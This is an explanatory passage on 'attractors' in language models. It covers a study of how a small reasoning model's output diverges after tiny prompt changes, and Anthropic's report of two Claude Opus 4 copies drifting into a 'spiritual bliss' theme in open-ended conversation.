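Jaca and colleagues instead studied a single long answer from a 1.5-billion-parameter model that reasons in text before answering. The model always picked the most likely token, so the same prompt gave the same answer. They changed the vectors representing the prompt by a tiny amount and compared the new answer with the original.

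In about 90 per cent of pairs, the model at first wrote the same tokens, and the difference between the hidden states sometimes shrank. Then one token differed, and the two texts quickly diverged. Jaca and colleagues regard this sensitivity, together with bounded states, as a signature of chaos.

In a chaotic system, tiny differences grow exponentially on average, at a rate called the Lyapunov exponent. The researchers could not reliably estimate this rate because the differences grew in jumps. A simpler explanation for the jumps is that when two candidate words score almost the same, an arbitrarily small change can reverse their order, just as 0.499 and 0.501 round to different whole numbers. Once one word differs, the model is continuing a different text. This makes the output unpredictable in practice without requiring steady exponential growth.

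The researchers also limited how far back the model could attend. With a window of one token, the difference could not spread, and the answers stayed the same. With slightly larger windows, the answers diverged almost at once. At intermediate sizes, the model could produce enough identical tokens to fill the window, so it could no longer attend to the altered prompt and the answers never diverged. With large windows, the answers did diverge, but later. This supports the claim that attention carries the difference forward, and shows that a small design choice can easily remove the sensitivity.

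Their plots of when the model returned to similar states resemble those of known chaotic systems, though regular stripes appeared when the model was writing lists. These results support describing the model as sensitive to small changes, but showing that it has a chaotic attractor would also require evidence that different starting texts lead to the same bounded set of states. Comparing slightly altered copies of one prompt cannot provide that evidence.

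### Conversations that drift to one theme

The loosest use of "attractor" is for whole conversations. Anthropic's May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4, a report on the model's behaviour and safety tests, describes conversations between two copies of the model that had no set task. The copies usually turned to consciousness and the nature of existence, then to gratitude and spiritual themes. By 30 turns, many conversations consisted largely of talk of cosmic unity, emoji or near-silence. Anthropic called this a "spiritual bliss attractor state" and said it had not trained the model to behave this way.

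Feedback could plausibly explain the drift. Both copies have the same tendencies, and every message stays in the text they read next. If a warm remark makes the next one slightly warmer, the effect accumulates over dozens of turns. Some conversations also reached the theme from quite different beginnings. In tests where the model had a specific task or role, about 13 per cent reached it within 50 turns. This suggests that the theme can emerge outside open-ended conversation, but that a task usually prevents it for at least that long.

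The end point here is a theme that readers recognise, and many different texts fit it. It may still be an attractor in the sense that suits random text generation, which is a region that conversations enter easily and seldom leave. Frequent arrival shows only that conversations enter it easily. To test whether they seldom leave, one could interrupt such a conversation with an ordinary request, let the copies deal with it, and then let them talk freely again. If the earlier messages were still in view, a return to the theme would be ambiguous, because the copies could be picking it up from those messages. Deleting them and keeping only the ordinary exchange would make the test more informative.
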